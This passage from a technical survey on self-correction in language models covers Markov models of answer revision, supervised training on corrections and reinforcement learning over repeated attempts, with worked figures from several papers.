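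Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted fixed and broken answers for 29 open models, and two of the results show how much the starting point matters. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, both fixed 35.0% of their wrong answers. The smaller model broke 19.1% of its right answers and the larger one only 5.4%. Yet the smaller model gained 25.5 points and the larger one lost 1.1. The smaller model started at 17.4%, far below its limit of about 65%, whereas the larger one started at 89.3%, a little above its limit of about 87%. (Llama-3.1-8B usually does far better than 17.4% on GSM8K, so some of its fixes were probably answers that the first attempt had cut short or formatted badly.)

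Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to work out CL and CS. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 lost four points on GSM8K after one round of revision. Reitich points out that this drop is consistent with GPT-4 fixing anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers.

### A worked example on MATH

Kumar and colleagues published the necessary counts for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 MATH problems, before and after they trained it by reinforcement learning over two attempts. The last three rows of the table apply the formulas to those counts.

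| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts | 263 (52.6%) | 300 (60.0%) |
| Wrong answers fixed | 23 (4.6%) | 29 (5.8%) |
| Right answers broken | 79 (15.8%) | 7 (1.4%) |
| CL | 184/263 = 0.70 | 293/300 = 0.977 |
| CS | 23/237 = 0.097 | 29/200 = 0.145 |
| Accuracy after one revision (measured) | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| CL − CS | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy after five revisions (calculated) | 27% | 76% |
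| Limit (calculated) | 24% | 86% |

The five-round accuracies and the limits are unmeasured extrapolations from one-round rates, so they may be wrong. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for a single revision and warn that later revisions may be less effective. The 86% limit also depends on only seven correct answers that revision made wrong. It would be 92% with four such answers and 81% with ten.

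Most of the rise in the limit comes from CL. If training had raised only CS, from 0.097 to 0.145, the limit would have gone from 24% to 33%. If it had raised only CL, the limit would have gone to 81%. The trained model learned mainly to stop spoiling its right answers. (The comparison is slightly unfair to CS, because the trained model's drafts were better and the problems it still got wrong were presumably harder.)

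### Tests of the formula

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on models that included GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen-Max and several open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, grade-school mathematics and programming. Each model revised its answers for five rounds, and accuracy was averaged over five sampled responses per question. Yang and colleagues estimated CL and CS from one round and compared the predicted accuracy curve with the measured one.

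For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability the model gave to each option, then showed it each option in turn as its previous answer and recorded the probabilities again. CL is the probability of the right option after the model sees the right option, and CS is the average probability of the right option after it sees a wrong one. The printed formula for CS doesn't divide by the total probability of the wrong options. If the calculation also left out this division, the estimates of CS were too low, but the good fit suggests a misprint. For open-ended tasks, they sampled many pairs of draft and revision and counted how often each kind of change occurred.

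The predicted accuracy curves were close to the measured ones. Llama3-8B reached the same final accuracy whatever starting accuracy the experimenters set, from 0% to 100%. When they asked it "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, its accuracy fell towards a limit below its starting point, as the theory predicts if a bad prompt lowers CL.

This evidence is decent, but weaker than the use of eight models and eight datasets might suggest. Yang and colleagues ran only some of the 64 possible combinations, mainly all eight datasets on GLM4-9B and all eight models on BoolQ. They judged the fit by looking at the curves and didn't report a figure for the error. The first round also fits almost automatically because CL and CS come from it, so rounds two to five are the real test.

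One paper says that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", since accuracy cannot pass the limit. That is too strong, because the limit applies to a given model with a given prompt, and training can change both rates.

### When some questions are harder than others

The formula assumes that the model's chance of giving a right answer depends only on whether its last answer was right. Yang and colleagues showed the model only its last answer, so earlier answers could not affect the next one, as they can in an ordinary conversation where the model sees the whole history. But wrong answers to the same question can still differ in how hard they are to correct. An arithmetic slip may be easier to correct than a misunderstanding of the question. After a few rounds, most of the slips have been corrected, and the remaining wrong answers are mostly the harder ones.

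The assumption that CL and CS stay constant across rounds is more doubtful for a whole dataset. CS is an average over the questions the model currently has wrong, and revision changes which questions those are. Suppose a model starts with every answer wrong and never breaks a right one. It fixes each wrong answer in half of the questions with probability 0.5 per round, and it never fixes the other half. CS is 1/4 in the first round. After that round, a quarter of all the answers are right and only a third of the wrong ones are fixable, so CS falls to 1/6.

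| Round | CS in that round | Actual accuracy | Formula with CS fixed at 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 1/6 | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 1/10 | 43.8% | 57.8% |
| 5 | 1/34 | 48.4% | 76.3% |
| Limit | 0 | 50% | 100% |

Yang and colleagues found that CL and CS stayed nearly constant for Llama3-8B. But constant rates can also come from a model whose answers don't depend on its draft. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and answers afresh in every round. Across the dataset, CL is then 0.82, CS is 0.18 and accuracy stays at 50%, exactly as the formula predicts, although no correction takes place. This could have happened in the main experiments, which prompted the model to revise by simply asking the question again. The test with different starting accuracies can't rule it out, because if each question has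 its own limit, the final accuracy is the average of those limits wherever the model starts.

Longer runs show that the effect of repeated revision varies widely between questions. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, applied the two-state model to each problem separately and had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model check and rewrite its solutions for up to 80 rounds. They focused on nine AIME problems that the model had failed to solve by majority vote over 128 attempts. The model solved five of them with 64 parallel chains of revisions and a vote at the end. Accuracy quickly settled at a high level on two of the five. It also settled quickly on two others, but many of the answers stayed wrong, and on the fifth it was still rising after 80 rounds.

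The accuracy of a chain of revisions settles above 50% if the model is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to break a right one, and a majority vote over enough chains then gives the right answer. But 64 chains of 80 rounds, with a check and a rewrite in each round, require over 10,000 responses per problem, so the comparison with 128 fresh attempts doesn't show that revision is the better use of computation.

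*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of repeated code repair by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also found that recovery from a failed first program depended overwhelmingly on the task. Reitich measured the two rates on arithmetic problems of five depths, with Mistral solving each problem again after reading a worked solution from Llama 3.2. Rates pooled over all depths predicted accuracy with an average error of 0.8 points when the mix of depths stayed the same. The average error rose to 7.1 points when the test contained only one depth, and using separate rates for each depth reduced it to 3.8.

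CL and CS also depend on the instruction. Zhang tried five ways of asking 11 models to revise the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral wording lowered it least. Wordings that pushed harder for a change led to additional revisions, but more of these made right answers wrong than made wrong answers right.

### Deciding when to revise

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, use the two-state model to decide which questions a model should revise and when it should stop. Write $a=1-\mathrm{CL}$ for the probability of breaking a right answer, $b=\mathrm{CS}$ for the probability of fixing a wrong one, and $p_0(q)$ for the probability that the first answer to question $q$ is right. Their condition for revising is

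$$p_0(q)<\frac{b}{a+b}+\sigma$$

They class revision as detrimental above this threshold and neutral exactly at it. The term $\sigma$ is a margin for errors in the model, and when $\sigma=0$ the condition follows from Yang and colleagues' formula. With a positive margin, the rule also recommends revising answers to some questions on which the two-state model predicts a loss, and guarantees only that the loss will be smaller than $\sigma$.

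Revision can stop once the predicted accuracy reaches a target $\tau$. If $\tau$ lies between the starting accuracy and the limit, the number of rounds needed is

$$i^*=\left\lceil\frac{\log\big((L-\tau)/(L-p_0)\big)}{\log(1-a-b)}\right\rceil$$

For the trained Gemini model, going from 60% to 80% would take eight rounds, if its rates held.

Wang and colleagues tried to predict $a$ and $b$ for each question, but the predictions were too unstable, so they used dataset averages. Averaging brings back the problem of mixed difficulty. If the dataset's limit is 86%, the rule skips revision on a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, even if revision would raise that to 99%. The rule also always revises questions that the model cannot fix.

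For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the predicted limits were off by an average of 2.88 points over five benchmarks. The error was at most 0.1 points on three of them, so it must have averaged about 7 on the other two. MarkovScale's practical gains were clearer. With QwQ-32B on MATH-500 and at most eight rounds, one version scored 96.6% using about 11,000 tokens per problem, while revising every time scored 94.6% using about 30,000. That version also uses a separate verifier model to score the answers, so it isn't purely intrinsic self-correction.

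A classifier can be trained to choose which answers to revise, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence in it. In Zhang's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ with its first answers, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% when it revised only the answers the classifier chose. But on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning, always revising raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the classifier left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't establish that the test data were independent of the training data in every case.

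### Revision as feedback control

Liu and Meng describe repeated revision as a feedback loop in which the same model is both the controller and the system under control. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) builds a more elaborate loop around GPT-4. A detector estimates the severity of an answer's errors from the agreement among five sampled solutions, the model's stated confidence in each step, and whether each step follows from the one before. A controller then writes an instruction for the type of error found, such as "recompute step 3". The loop stops when the severity score levels off or after three rounds. If the score rises by more than 0.1, the system returns to the previous answer.

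In the two-state model, restoring an earlier answer is a way to raise CL. On 440 reasoning tasks that Wu and colleagues constructed, the system reached 79.8% accuracy, or 77.1% without the restoring step, compared with 73.6% for the best alternative. The full system made 14.7 model calls per task, more than twice as many as that alternative.

The control-theory terms sound more rigorous than they are. "Overshoot" here means that the detector's severity score went up, which is different from a right answer becoming wrong. Wu and colleagues say they use control theory as a design vocabulary and offer no formal proof of stability.

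### What the model implies for a training objective

A training objective can raise CS (the rate at which a model fixes wrong answers), CL (the rate at which it keeps right ones), or both. The long-run odds of a right answer are $\mathrm{CS}/(1-\mathrm{CL})$, so halving the rate at which the model breaks right answers, $1-\mathrm{CL}$, raises these odds as much as doubling CS. Liu, Zheng and colleagues suggest training objectives that target the two rates explicitly.

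Accuracy after one revision is $\mathrm{CL}\cdot\mathrm{Acc}_0+\mathrm{CS}\cdot(1-\mathrm{Acc}_0)$, so the relative importance of CL and CS depends on how many drafts are right. If 90% are right, a one-point rise in CL raises accuracy nine times as much as a one-point rise in CS. A reward for accurate revisions therefore mostly encourages a strong model to leave right answers alone. The easiest way to do that is behaviour collapse, in which CL is 1, CS is 0 and the formula for the limit becomes 0/0. One of the supervised methods that Kumar and colleagues tried ended up with exactly these rates, scoring 55.0% both before and after revision.

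Maximizing the limit would also be a poor objective, because the limit doesn't depend on how accurate the first drafts are or how many rounds the model takes to approach it. A policy with CL at 1 and CS at 0.02 has a limit of 100%, while one with CL at 0.95 and CS at 0.30 has a limit of 86%. Starting from 60%, the first policy reaches 60.8% after one round and the second reaches 69.0%. The first would need 51 rounds to overtake the second.

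## Supervised learning on examples of correction

The most direct way to teach a model to correct itself is to show it corrections. The developer collects triples of a prompt $x$, a draft $y$ and a better response $y'$, and trains the policy to make $y'$ as probable as possible once it has read the draft:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,y')\sim D}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x,y,p)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset and $p$ is the instruction to revise. The objective contains no reward, so what the model learns depends on which drafts and corrections go into $D$.

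### Ways of building the data

People or stronger models can write the corrections, but many methods take them from the model's own responses and use a checker to pick out the good ones. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, divided the work between two networks, a generator that writes the draft and a corrector that revises it, and trained only the corrector. They drew several responses to each prompt, scored each with a function $v$, and formed every pair in which one response scored higher than another. They then sampled pairs for training with probability

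$$P(x,y,y')\;\propto\;\exp\big(\alpha\,[v(y')-v(y)]+\beta\,s(y,y')\big)$$

normalised over the corrections available for each draft. The function $s$ measures how similar the two responses are, so a large $\alpha$ favours big improvements and a large $\beta$ favours small edits. If a wrong draft has two possible corrections with similarities of 0.9 and 0.4, then at $\beta=5$ the closer one is chosen 92% of the time. For mathematics, $v$ was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every pair then improves by exactly 1, so $\alpha$ has no effect on which correction a draft gets and only closeness matters. After each round of training, the corrector wrote new corrections, which joined the pool for the next round.

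With GPT-Neo 1.3B as both generator and corrector, one correction raised accuracy from 60.0% to 98.3% on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and from 8.6% to 21.3% on GSM8K. In one case the corrector added a missing line that converted minutes to hours. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from the corrector learning to solve the problems better, since it trained on many correct solutions. The generator never changed, so it produced the corrector's initial training drafts and the drafts corrected in use in the same way. This consistency isn't guaranteed when a single policy writes both drafts and revisions.

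Kumar and colleagues tested two ways of building data to train a single model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to correct itself. The first follows STaR, a 2022 method that trains a model on its own successful reasoning. They had the model attempt each MATH problem twice, then trained it on the traces in which it turned a wrong draft into a right revision. They ran this process three times. The second, Pair-SFT, adapts the method of Welleck and colleagues. It joins a wrong response and a right response to the same problem, as if the model had revised the first into the second.

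Corrections can also appear inside a solution, immediately after the mistake. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) include such solutions in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training.

### When the optimum ignores the draft

Let $q(y'\mid x,y)$ be the distribution of corrections in the data for a given prompt and draft. The average loss on that prompt and draft is

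$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim q}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x,y)\big]=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ doesn't depend on the policy, so the loss is smallest when $\pi_\theta=q$, as in any maximum likelihood training.

Suppose a developer pairs responses at random, drawing $y$ from the wrong responses to $x$ and $y'$ from the right ones. Given the prompt, the two draws are independent, so

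$$q(y'\mid x,y)=\frac{q_{\text{wrong}}(y\mid x)\,q_{\text{right}}(y'\mid x)}{q_{\text{wrong}}(y\mid x)}=q_{\text{right}}(y'\mid x)$$

Given $x$, the target answer does not depend on the draft, so a policy that ignores the draft and writes a correct answer from scratch achieves the lowest possible loss without learning to correct anything. In general, reading the draft can lower the loss by at most the mutual information $I(y;y'\mid x)$, which is zero here.

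For example, suppose a problem can be solved by algebra or by geometry, and the two methods are equally common among the right responses and among the wrong ones. Random pairing matches an algebraic draft containing one slip to a geometric solution half the time, so the draft doesn't help to predict the correction. If the developer instead pairs each draft with the closest right solution, the draft's method predicts the correction's method, and the mutual information between draft and correction is at least one bit. The closeness term of Welleck and colleagues creates this kind of dependence. With $\beta=0$ and a 0-or-1 score, their scheme reduces to random pairing. Pairing by closeness may still not teach a model to find errors, because the model can pick up most of the available information by copying the draft's approach.

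The derivation concerns only the optimum, where the policy answers every training problem correctly. The draft may still help a real model that can't solve a problem from scratch, because it can contain sound intermediate steps that the model would otherwise have to work out again. So under random pairing, a model can ignore its draft but isn't forced to.

In filtered traces, the model wrote each revision with the draft in view, so the revision can depend on the draft. But every draft is wrong, so the loss doesn't constrain what the policy does with a correct one. Adding examples in which both the draft and the revision are correct fills this gap, but it can also train the model to leave wrong answers unchanged. A model that cannot tell correct drafts from wrong ones has to make the same prediction for both. If half of the examples keep the draft's answer and the other half change it to one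 of many different answers, keeping the answer is the most likely single outcome, and a model that always writes its most probable token will tend to keep every answer.

### Results on Gemini 1.5 Flash

The table gives Kumar and colleagues' results on 500 MATH problems, along with CL and CS calculated from those results. "Plus right-to-right" means that the training data also included examples in which both the draft and the revision were right.

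| Training data | Draft (%) | Revision (%) | Change (points) | Wrong to right (%) | Right to wrong (%) | CL | CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Filtered traces | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Filtered traces plus right-to-right | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
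| Pairs plus right-to-right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Training on filtered traces alone made the model change more right answers to wrong ones than it had before, as one might expect when every draft in the data needs changing. Adding examples in which both the draft and the revision were right largely stopped this, but also halved the rate at which the model fixed wrong answers. When the model was trained on pairs instead, adding these examples stopped it from changing any answers.

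In the best result, a gain of 1.8 points, the model fixed 27 wrong answers and broke 18 right ones. With counts this small, a difference of nine could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement over the untrained model came from breaking fewer right answers, since CS rose only from 0.10 to 0.11.

Kumar and colleagues also measured edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the revision, divided by the total length of both. Before fine-tuning, the model sometimes rewrote large parts of its draft, while the fine-tuned models often changed nothing. The researchers interpret this lack of changes as a form of behaviour collapse, but it could also occur if a model ignores its draft and solves the problem again. The evaluation used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token, so solving the same problem twice may well produce nearly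 the same text.

A further test measured how often the model, during Pair-SFT training, corrected a fixed set of drafts from the initial model and how often it corrected drafts it had just written itself. Its correction rate on the fixed drafts rose, though only slightly on problems outside the training set, while the rate on its own drafts fell substantially.

The same thing seems to happen in programming. Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, nearly as much as reinforcement learning did. But when the model revised its own programs on HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.8 points from draft to revision, whereas the untrained model had gained 3.0. (The two tests use different problems, so the comparison is less clean than the one on MATH.)

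### Why errors compound

The theory behind distribution shift comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies a teacher's decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's mistakes can compound. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and the learner departs from the teacher with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, measured in situations that the teacher visits. One mistake can put the learner in a situation that the teacher never visited. The training data contains no guidance for that situation, so the learner may go wrong at every remaining step. A mistake at step $t$ then costs up to $T-t+1$, and adding up $\epsilon(T-t+1)$ over all steps gives about $\epsilon T^2/2$. Their bound on the total cost $J$ has the same quadratic form, where $\pi^*$ is the teacher:

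$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts, the teacher labels each situation the learner reached with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. This repeats for many rounds. Let $\epsilon'$ be the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. Then

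$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon'$$

With $T=100$ and an error rate of 0.001, the quadratic bound allows ten extra mistakes. If a mistake takes at most two steps to repair ($u=2$), the bound for on-policy training (training on the learner's own situations) allows 0.2. The comparison assumes that the learner can reach the same error rate in its own situations, which may be harder. The formal guarantee for DAgger also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. If mistakes cannot be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the two bounds equal.

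In text generation, each token is a step, and a model normally can't take a token back. It can still write that a step was wrong and redo it. This keeps $u$ small, but only if the model has learned to recover from that kind of mistake.

With only two turns, a draft and one revision, the main concern is how far the drafts in the data differ from the model's own. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between these two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of drafts. The model's error rate when revising its own drafts can exceed its error rate on the training drafts by at most $\delta$. When the training drafts come from the starting model, $\delta$ begins at zero and grows as training changes the policy, which is consistent with what happened to Gemini.

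Later theory makes compounding look less inevitable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed maximum likelihood, the loss actually used to train language models. It proved that the learner falls short of a deterministic teacher by at most order $R\log|\Pi|/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the maximum total reward and $|\Pi|$ is again the number of available policies. The bound doesn't depend on the number of steps. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse.

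That result requires that the learner can represent the teacher's policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where it can't, measuring error by the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and teacher's distributions over whole responses. Next-token training can leave this distance larger than the best available policy's by a factor proportional to the length of the response. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any objective that adds up a loss over tokens has this problem, including the objectives used in on-policy imitation. A different kind of estimator avoids it but requires too much computation to be practical.

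Corrections selected with an answer key probably fall under the unfavourable case. The filtered data resembles the output of a teacher that gets every problem right, and a model that makes mistakes on hard problems may be unable to represent such a teacher. In that case, on-policy data removes the mismatch between the drafts in the training data and the model's own drafts, but the learner still can't do everything the teacher can.

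### Adding a backspace

In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) applied imitation learning to text by giving a language model a backspace action that deletes its last token. To demonstrate the action, they inserted random tokens into the training text, each followed by a backspace. They also replaced the maximum likelihood objective, which averages only over sequences in the data and so barely constrains what the model does after an unusual token. Their loss compares the training text with text the model generates, and penalises sequences that the model produces but the data does not contain.

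The SequenceMatch paper fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and scored its text with MAUVE, which measures similarity to human writing (higher is better). Ordinary training scored 0.85, and adding backspace examples gave 0.84. SequenceMatch, whose loss also uses the model's own text, scored 0.91. So the backspace examples did not raise the score by themselves and helped only when combined with that loss. A simpler method that penalises repetition scored 0.89, and its difference from SequenceMatch was within the margin of error.

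In a separate test on arithmetic in different number bases, inserting wrong digits, which resemble real mistakes, improved accuracy under both maximum likelihood with backspaces and SequenceMatch. Inserting tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary improved accuracy only under SequenceMatch, and by less than wrong digits did.

In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) found a similar limit in small models that write with a movable cursor. The training text contained wrong tokens that were copied from nearby positions and then deleted. After training, the models had a probability of about 0.86 of deleting a token they had just repeated, and at most 0.04 of deleting a correct one. They rarely caught plausible but wrong substitutes. The models had learned to spot the kind of error in their training data, which covers only a small part of the errors a writer can make.

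### Mistakes and retries in pretraining

Ye and colleagues used synthetic mathematics problems, which let them control every error. A program generates each problem as a network of quantities, some of which depend on others, and the solution computes them one at a time. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity before computing the ones it depends on. The researchers inserted such a mistake before a step with a chosen probability, called the *retry rate*, and followed it with a marker for going back and then the correct step.

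In this format, after the solution names a quantity, the next token is the marker if that quantity can't yet be computed and the start of a calculation if it can. The model has to check whether the quantity can be computed to predict this token well, so the loss trains it to check. The correct step after the marker doesn't depend on which wrong quantity came before, so the model learns to detect an error and try again rather than to repair a particular mistake.

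The table shows average accuracy over all the tests and accuracy on one of the hardest sets, whose problems need 23 operations, compared with at most 15 in training. All the models pretrained from scratch were trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more mistakes in their data trained on fewer problems.

| Training | Retry rate | Average accuracy (%) | 23 operations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
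| Pretraining without errors | 0 | 91.8 | 77.7 |
| Pretraining with retries | 0.1 | 94.9 | 90.6 |
| Pretraining with retries | 0.2 | 96.2 | 91.6 |
| Pretraining with retries | 0.5 | 97.5 | 93.6 |
| Pretraining with fake mistakes | 0.1 | 95.5 | 90.1 |
| Pretraining with fake mistakes | 0.5 | 74.6 | 61.1 |
| Error-free pretraining, then best light fine-tuning on retries | 0.2 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| Error-free pretraining, then full training on retries | 0.2 | 96.9 | 88.3 |

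Models trained on mistakes still made few of them. At a retry rate of 0.2, the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even when the researchers included the mistakes in the loss. If a step has two right continuations and eight wrong ones, even at a retry rate of 0.5 each right one has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%. A model that favours its most probable tokens will therefore nearly always start with a right one.

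Fake mistakes are easier to produce than real ones. Each is made by inserting a quantity from later in the same solution at an earlier step, without checking whether the model could already have computed it there. Fake mistakes worked almost as well as real ones at low rates but badly at a rate of 0.5, perhaps because the data then marked too many acceptable steps as errors.

Ye and colleagues also examined models trained only on correct solutions. They fitted a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to predict whether the quantity just named could be computed yet. The probe was right 99% of the time overall, and it detected the model's first mistake in a solution about 60% of the time. So the model's activations often contain evidence of an error as soon as the model has made it, even though the model continues the solution.

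Using the probe to correct the model helped little. Whenever the probe detected an error, the researchers deleted the sentence and had the model write it again. On problems with 23 operations, this raised accuracy from 78% to only 80%, while pretraining on retries raised it to as much as 95%. The probe missed about four in ten of the mistakes that mattered. Deleting the sentence also removed the failed attempt, which the retry format keeps in the context, so the model could make the same choice again.

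The light fine-tuning in the table is LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. It barely improved on the error-free model, and with the fewest added weights it reduced average accuracy to 85.2%. Full training on retries after error-free pretraining worked, but used twice as many tokens in total. Ye and colleagues conclude that error correction belongs in pretraining. This conclusion is well supported for these problems, where the inserted mistakes are exactly the kind that the models make, but nobody can match inserted mistakes to the models' own so closely on ordinary text. *RetrySQL* (2025) applied the format to writing database queries and used a similar probe to test whether wrong steps can be detected from the model's internal states.

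### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The close match between inserted and natural errors now looks essential. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into reasoning, left those errors out of the loss, and trained models to detect and fix them. Performance did not improve significantly even on simple synthetic tasks. The models corrected their own errors less well than inserted ones, even when the inserted errors covered most of the kinds the models made. When a model detected its own error, it often repeated that error in the correction.

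Developers have responded by collecting errors from models closer to the one they are training. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) ran a language-model agent 16 times on each training task and had an expert annotate every turn. This amounts to one round of DAgger, so the data becomes outdated as the agent improves. *Motif 3* (2026) used a preliminary model to find decisions that tend to go wrong, obtained corrected actions for similar cases, and trained the final Motif 3 model on them, starting from the pretrained checkpoint. The errors therefore came from a related model rather than the final one.

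*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) compares sources of training data for Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Before training on any of this data, the model solved 41.0% of the puzzles.

| Source of the training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The model's own right first attempts | 55.2 |
| Llama 70B | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 |
| The model's own revisions, filtered for correctness | 63.0 |
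| The same model after reinforcement learning | about 88 |

The model learned more from revisions than from first attempts, but training on revisions not filtered for correctness made it worse. The paper concludes that matching the model's own distribution matters more than the quality of the teacher. The figures only partly support this. The model's own first attempts match its distribution best, yet they were less useful than answers from larger models. The model trained with reinforcement learning was also much better at the puzzle, which could account for the 88%.

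Several results suggest that supervised training improves answers without improving correction. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on traces for 6,000 problems, each of which had both a trace that corrected a wrong answer and a trace that only confirmed a right one. They varied the share of correcting traces from 0% to 100%. Training mainly improved the accuracy of the first answer, not the rate at which the models corrected wrong answers. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning left this correction rate at about 29% for a 7-billion-parameter model on science questions, the same as before training. The paper's own method, which distils what the model finds through repeated attempts back into the model, raised the rate to about 51%, measured on the training problems. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language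 Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning can also make a model attempt more corrections without making them succeed more often.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tests the objective most directly, in a small experiment. The researchers stopped Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters after an error, had a teacher that knew the solution write corrections, and kept the ones that a verifier accepted. They then replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the updates in another training method with supervised learning on these corrections. The more corrections the models trained on, the better they predicted new ones on held-out questions. But when the models had to continue from an error, all three versions did worse than the unmodified method. The held-out sets had only 25 and 20 questions, so how much worse is uncertain. Still, the experiment distinguishes predicting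 a correction from producing one, which the likelihood objective does not do.

Supervised corrections may be more useful as preparation for reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own drafts throughout. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models Korean mathematics problems with the models' own wrong solutions. After reinforcement learning alone, the models showed real self-correction in only 2–29% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. Reinforcement learning worked better after fine-tuning on correction traces that moved gradually from English into Korean. The researchers attribute the improvement to the traces drawing out reasoning that the models could already do in English.

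## Reinforcement learning over two attempts

Reinforcement learning largely removes the mismatch between the training drafts and the model's own drafts, but it doesn't remove behaviour collapse. SCoRe, the method of Kumar and colleagues, tries to prevent collapse by training in two stages and adding a bonus for improving on the draft.

### RISE: whole answers as moves

SCoRe builds on the formulation in *Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which treats repeated attempts as a *Markov decision process*. This is the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Here the state is the problem plus all earlier answers and instructions, and an action is a whole response. The new state is the old one followed by the response and a fixed request to try again. The objective is again the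 summed reward, now over any number of attempts.

Their method, RISE, works in rounds. The current model makes several attempts in a row at each training problem. For each state it reaches, either a stronger model supplies a better response, or the model writes 16 candidates itself and the checker picks the best. The model then trains on these responses, with the log-probability of each one weighted by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\tau$ is a constant. This is DAgger with reward weights. If $q(y\mid s)$ is the distribution of collected responses in state $s$, a flexible enough policy does best at

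$$\pi(y\mid s)\;\propto\;q(y\mid s)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

This has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, with the collected responses in place of the reference policy and $\tau$ in place of $\beta$. The objective weights each response only by its own reward, so a draft gets no credit for the revision that follows it. Qu and colleagues found that these weights favoured easy problems, where rewards were already high, and fixed this by measuring rewards relative to each problem's average.

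They also suggest why several attempts might do better than one. A network of fixed size can represent only some distributions over answers in a single pass. If it writes a chain of attempts and only the last one counts, the distribution of that last answer can be more complicated. As evidence, they show that the model fitted correct responses better when its earlier attempts were in the context. They don't expect this to help with factual questions, where the model lacks knowledge rather than computation.

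The table compares two ways of using five responses after RISE training. One takes a majority vote over five independent answers, and the other takes a vote over five successive attempts. All figures are percentages.

| Model and benchmark | Source of better responses | One answer | Five fresh answers | Five successive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | Stronger model | 37.3 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
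| Llama 2 7B, MATH | Stronger model | 5.8 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Stronger model | 35.3 | 50.6 | 59.2 |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | Stronger model | 6.7 | 9.5 | 18.4 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | The model itself | 36.8 | 44.4 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | The model itself | 65.6 | 80.7 | 73.8 |

Successive attempts matched or beat fresh ones with a stronger model's help, but scored 5 to 7 points lower with only the model's own samples. Qu and colleagues attribute this gap to having enough compute for only one round of self-supervised training. The stronger model's answers don't explain the whole advantage in the other rows. When Llama 2 was trained on the same answers as ordinary single responses, a vote over five successive attempts reached only 34.0% on GSM8K. The last column combines voting with revision, so it doesn't give the accuracy of any particular revision.

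### Why reward alone can end in copying

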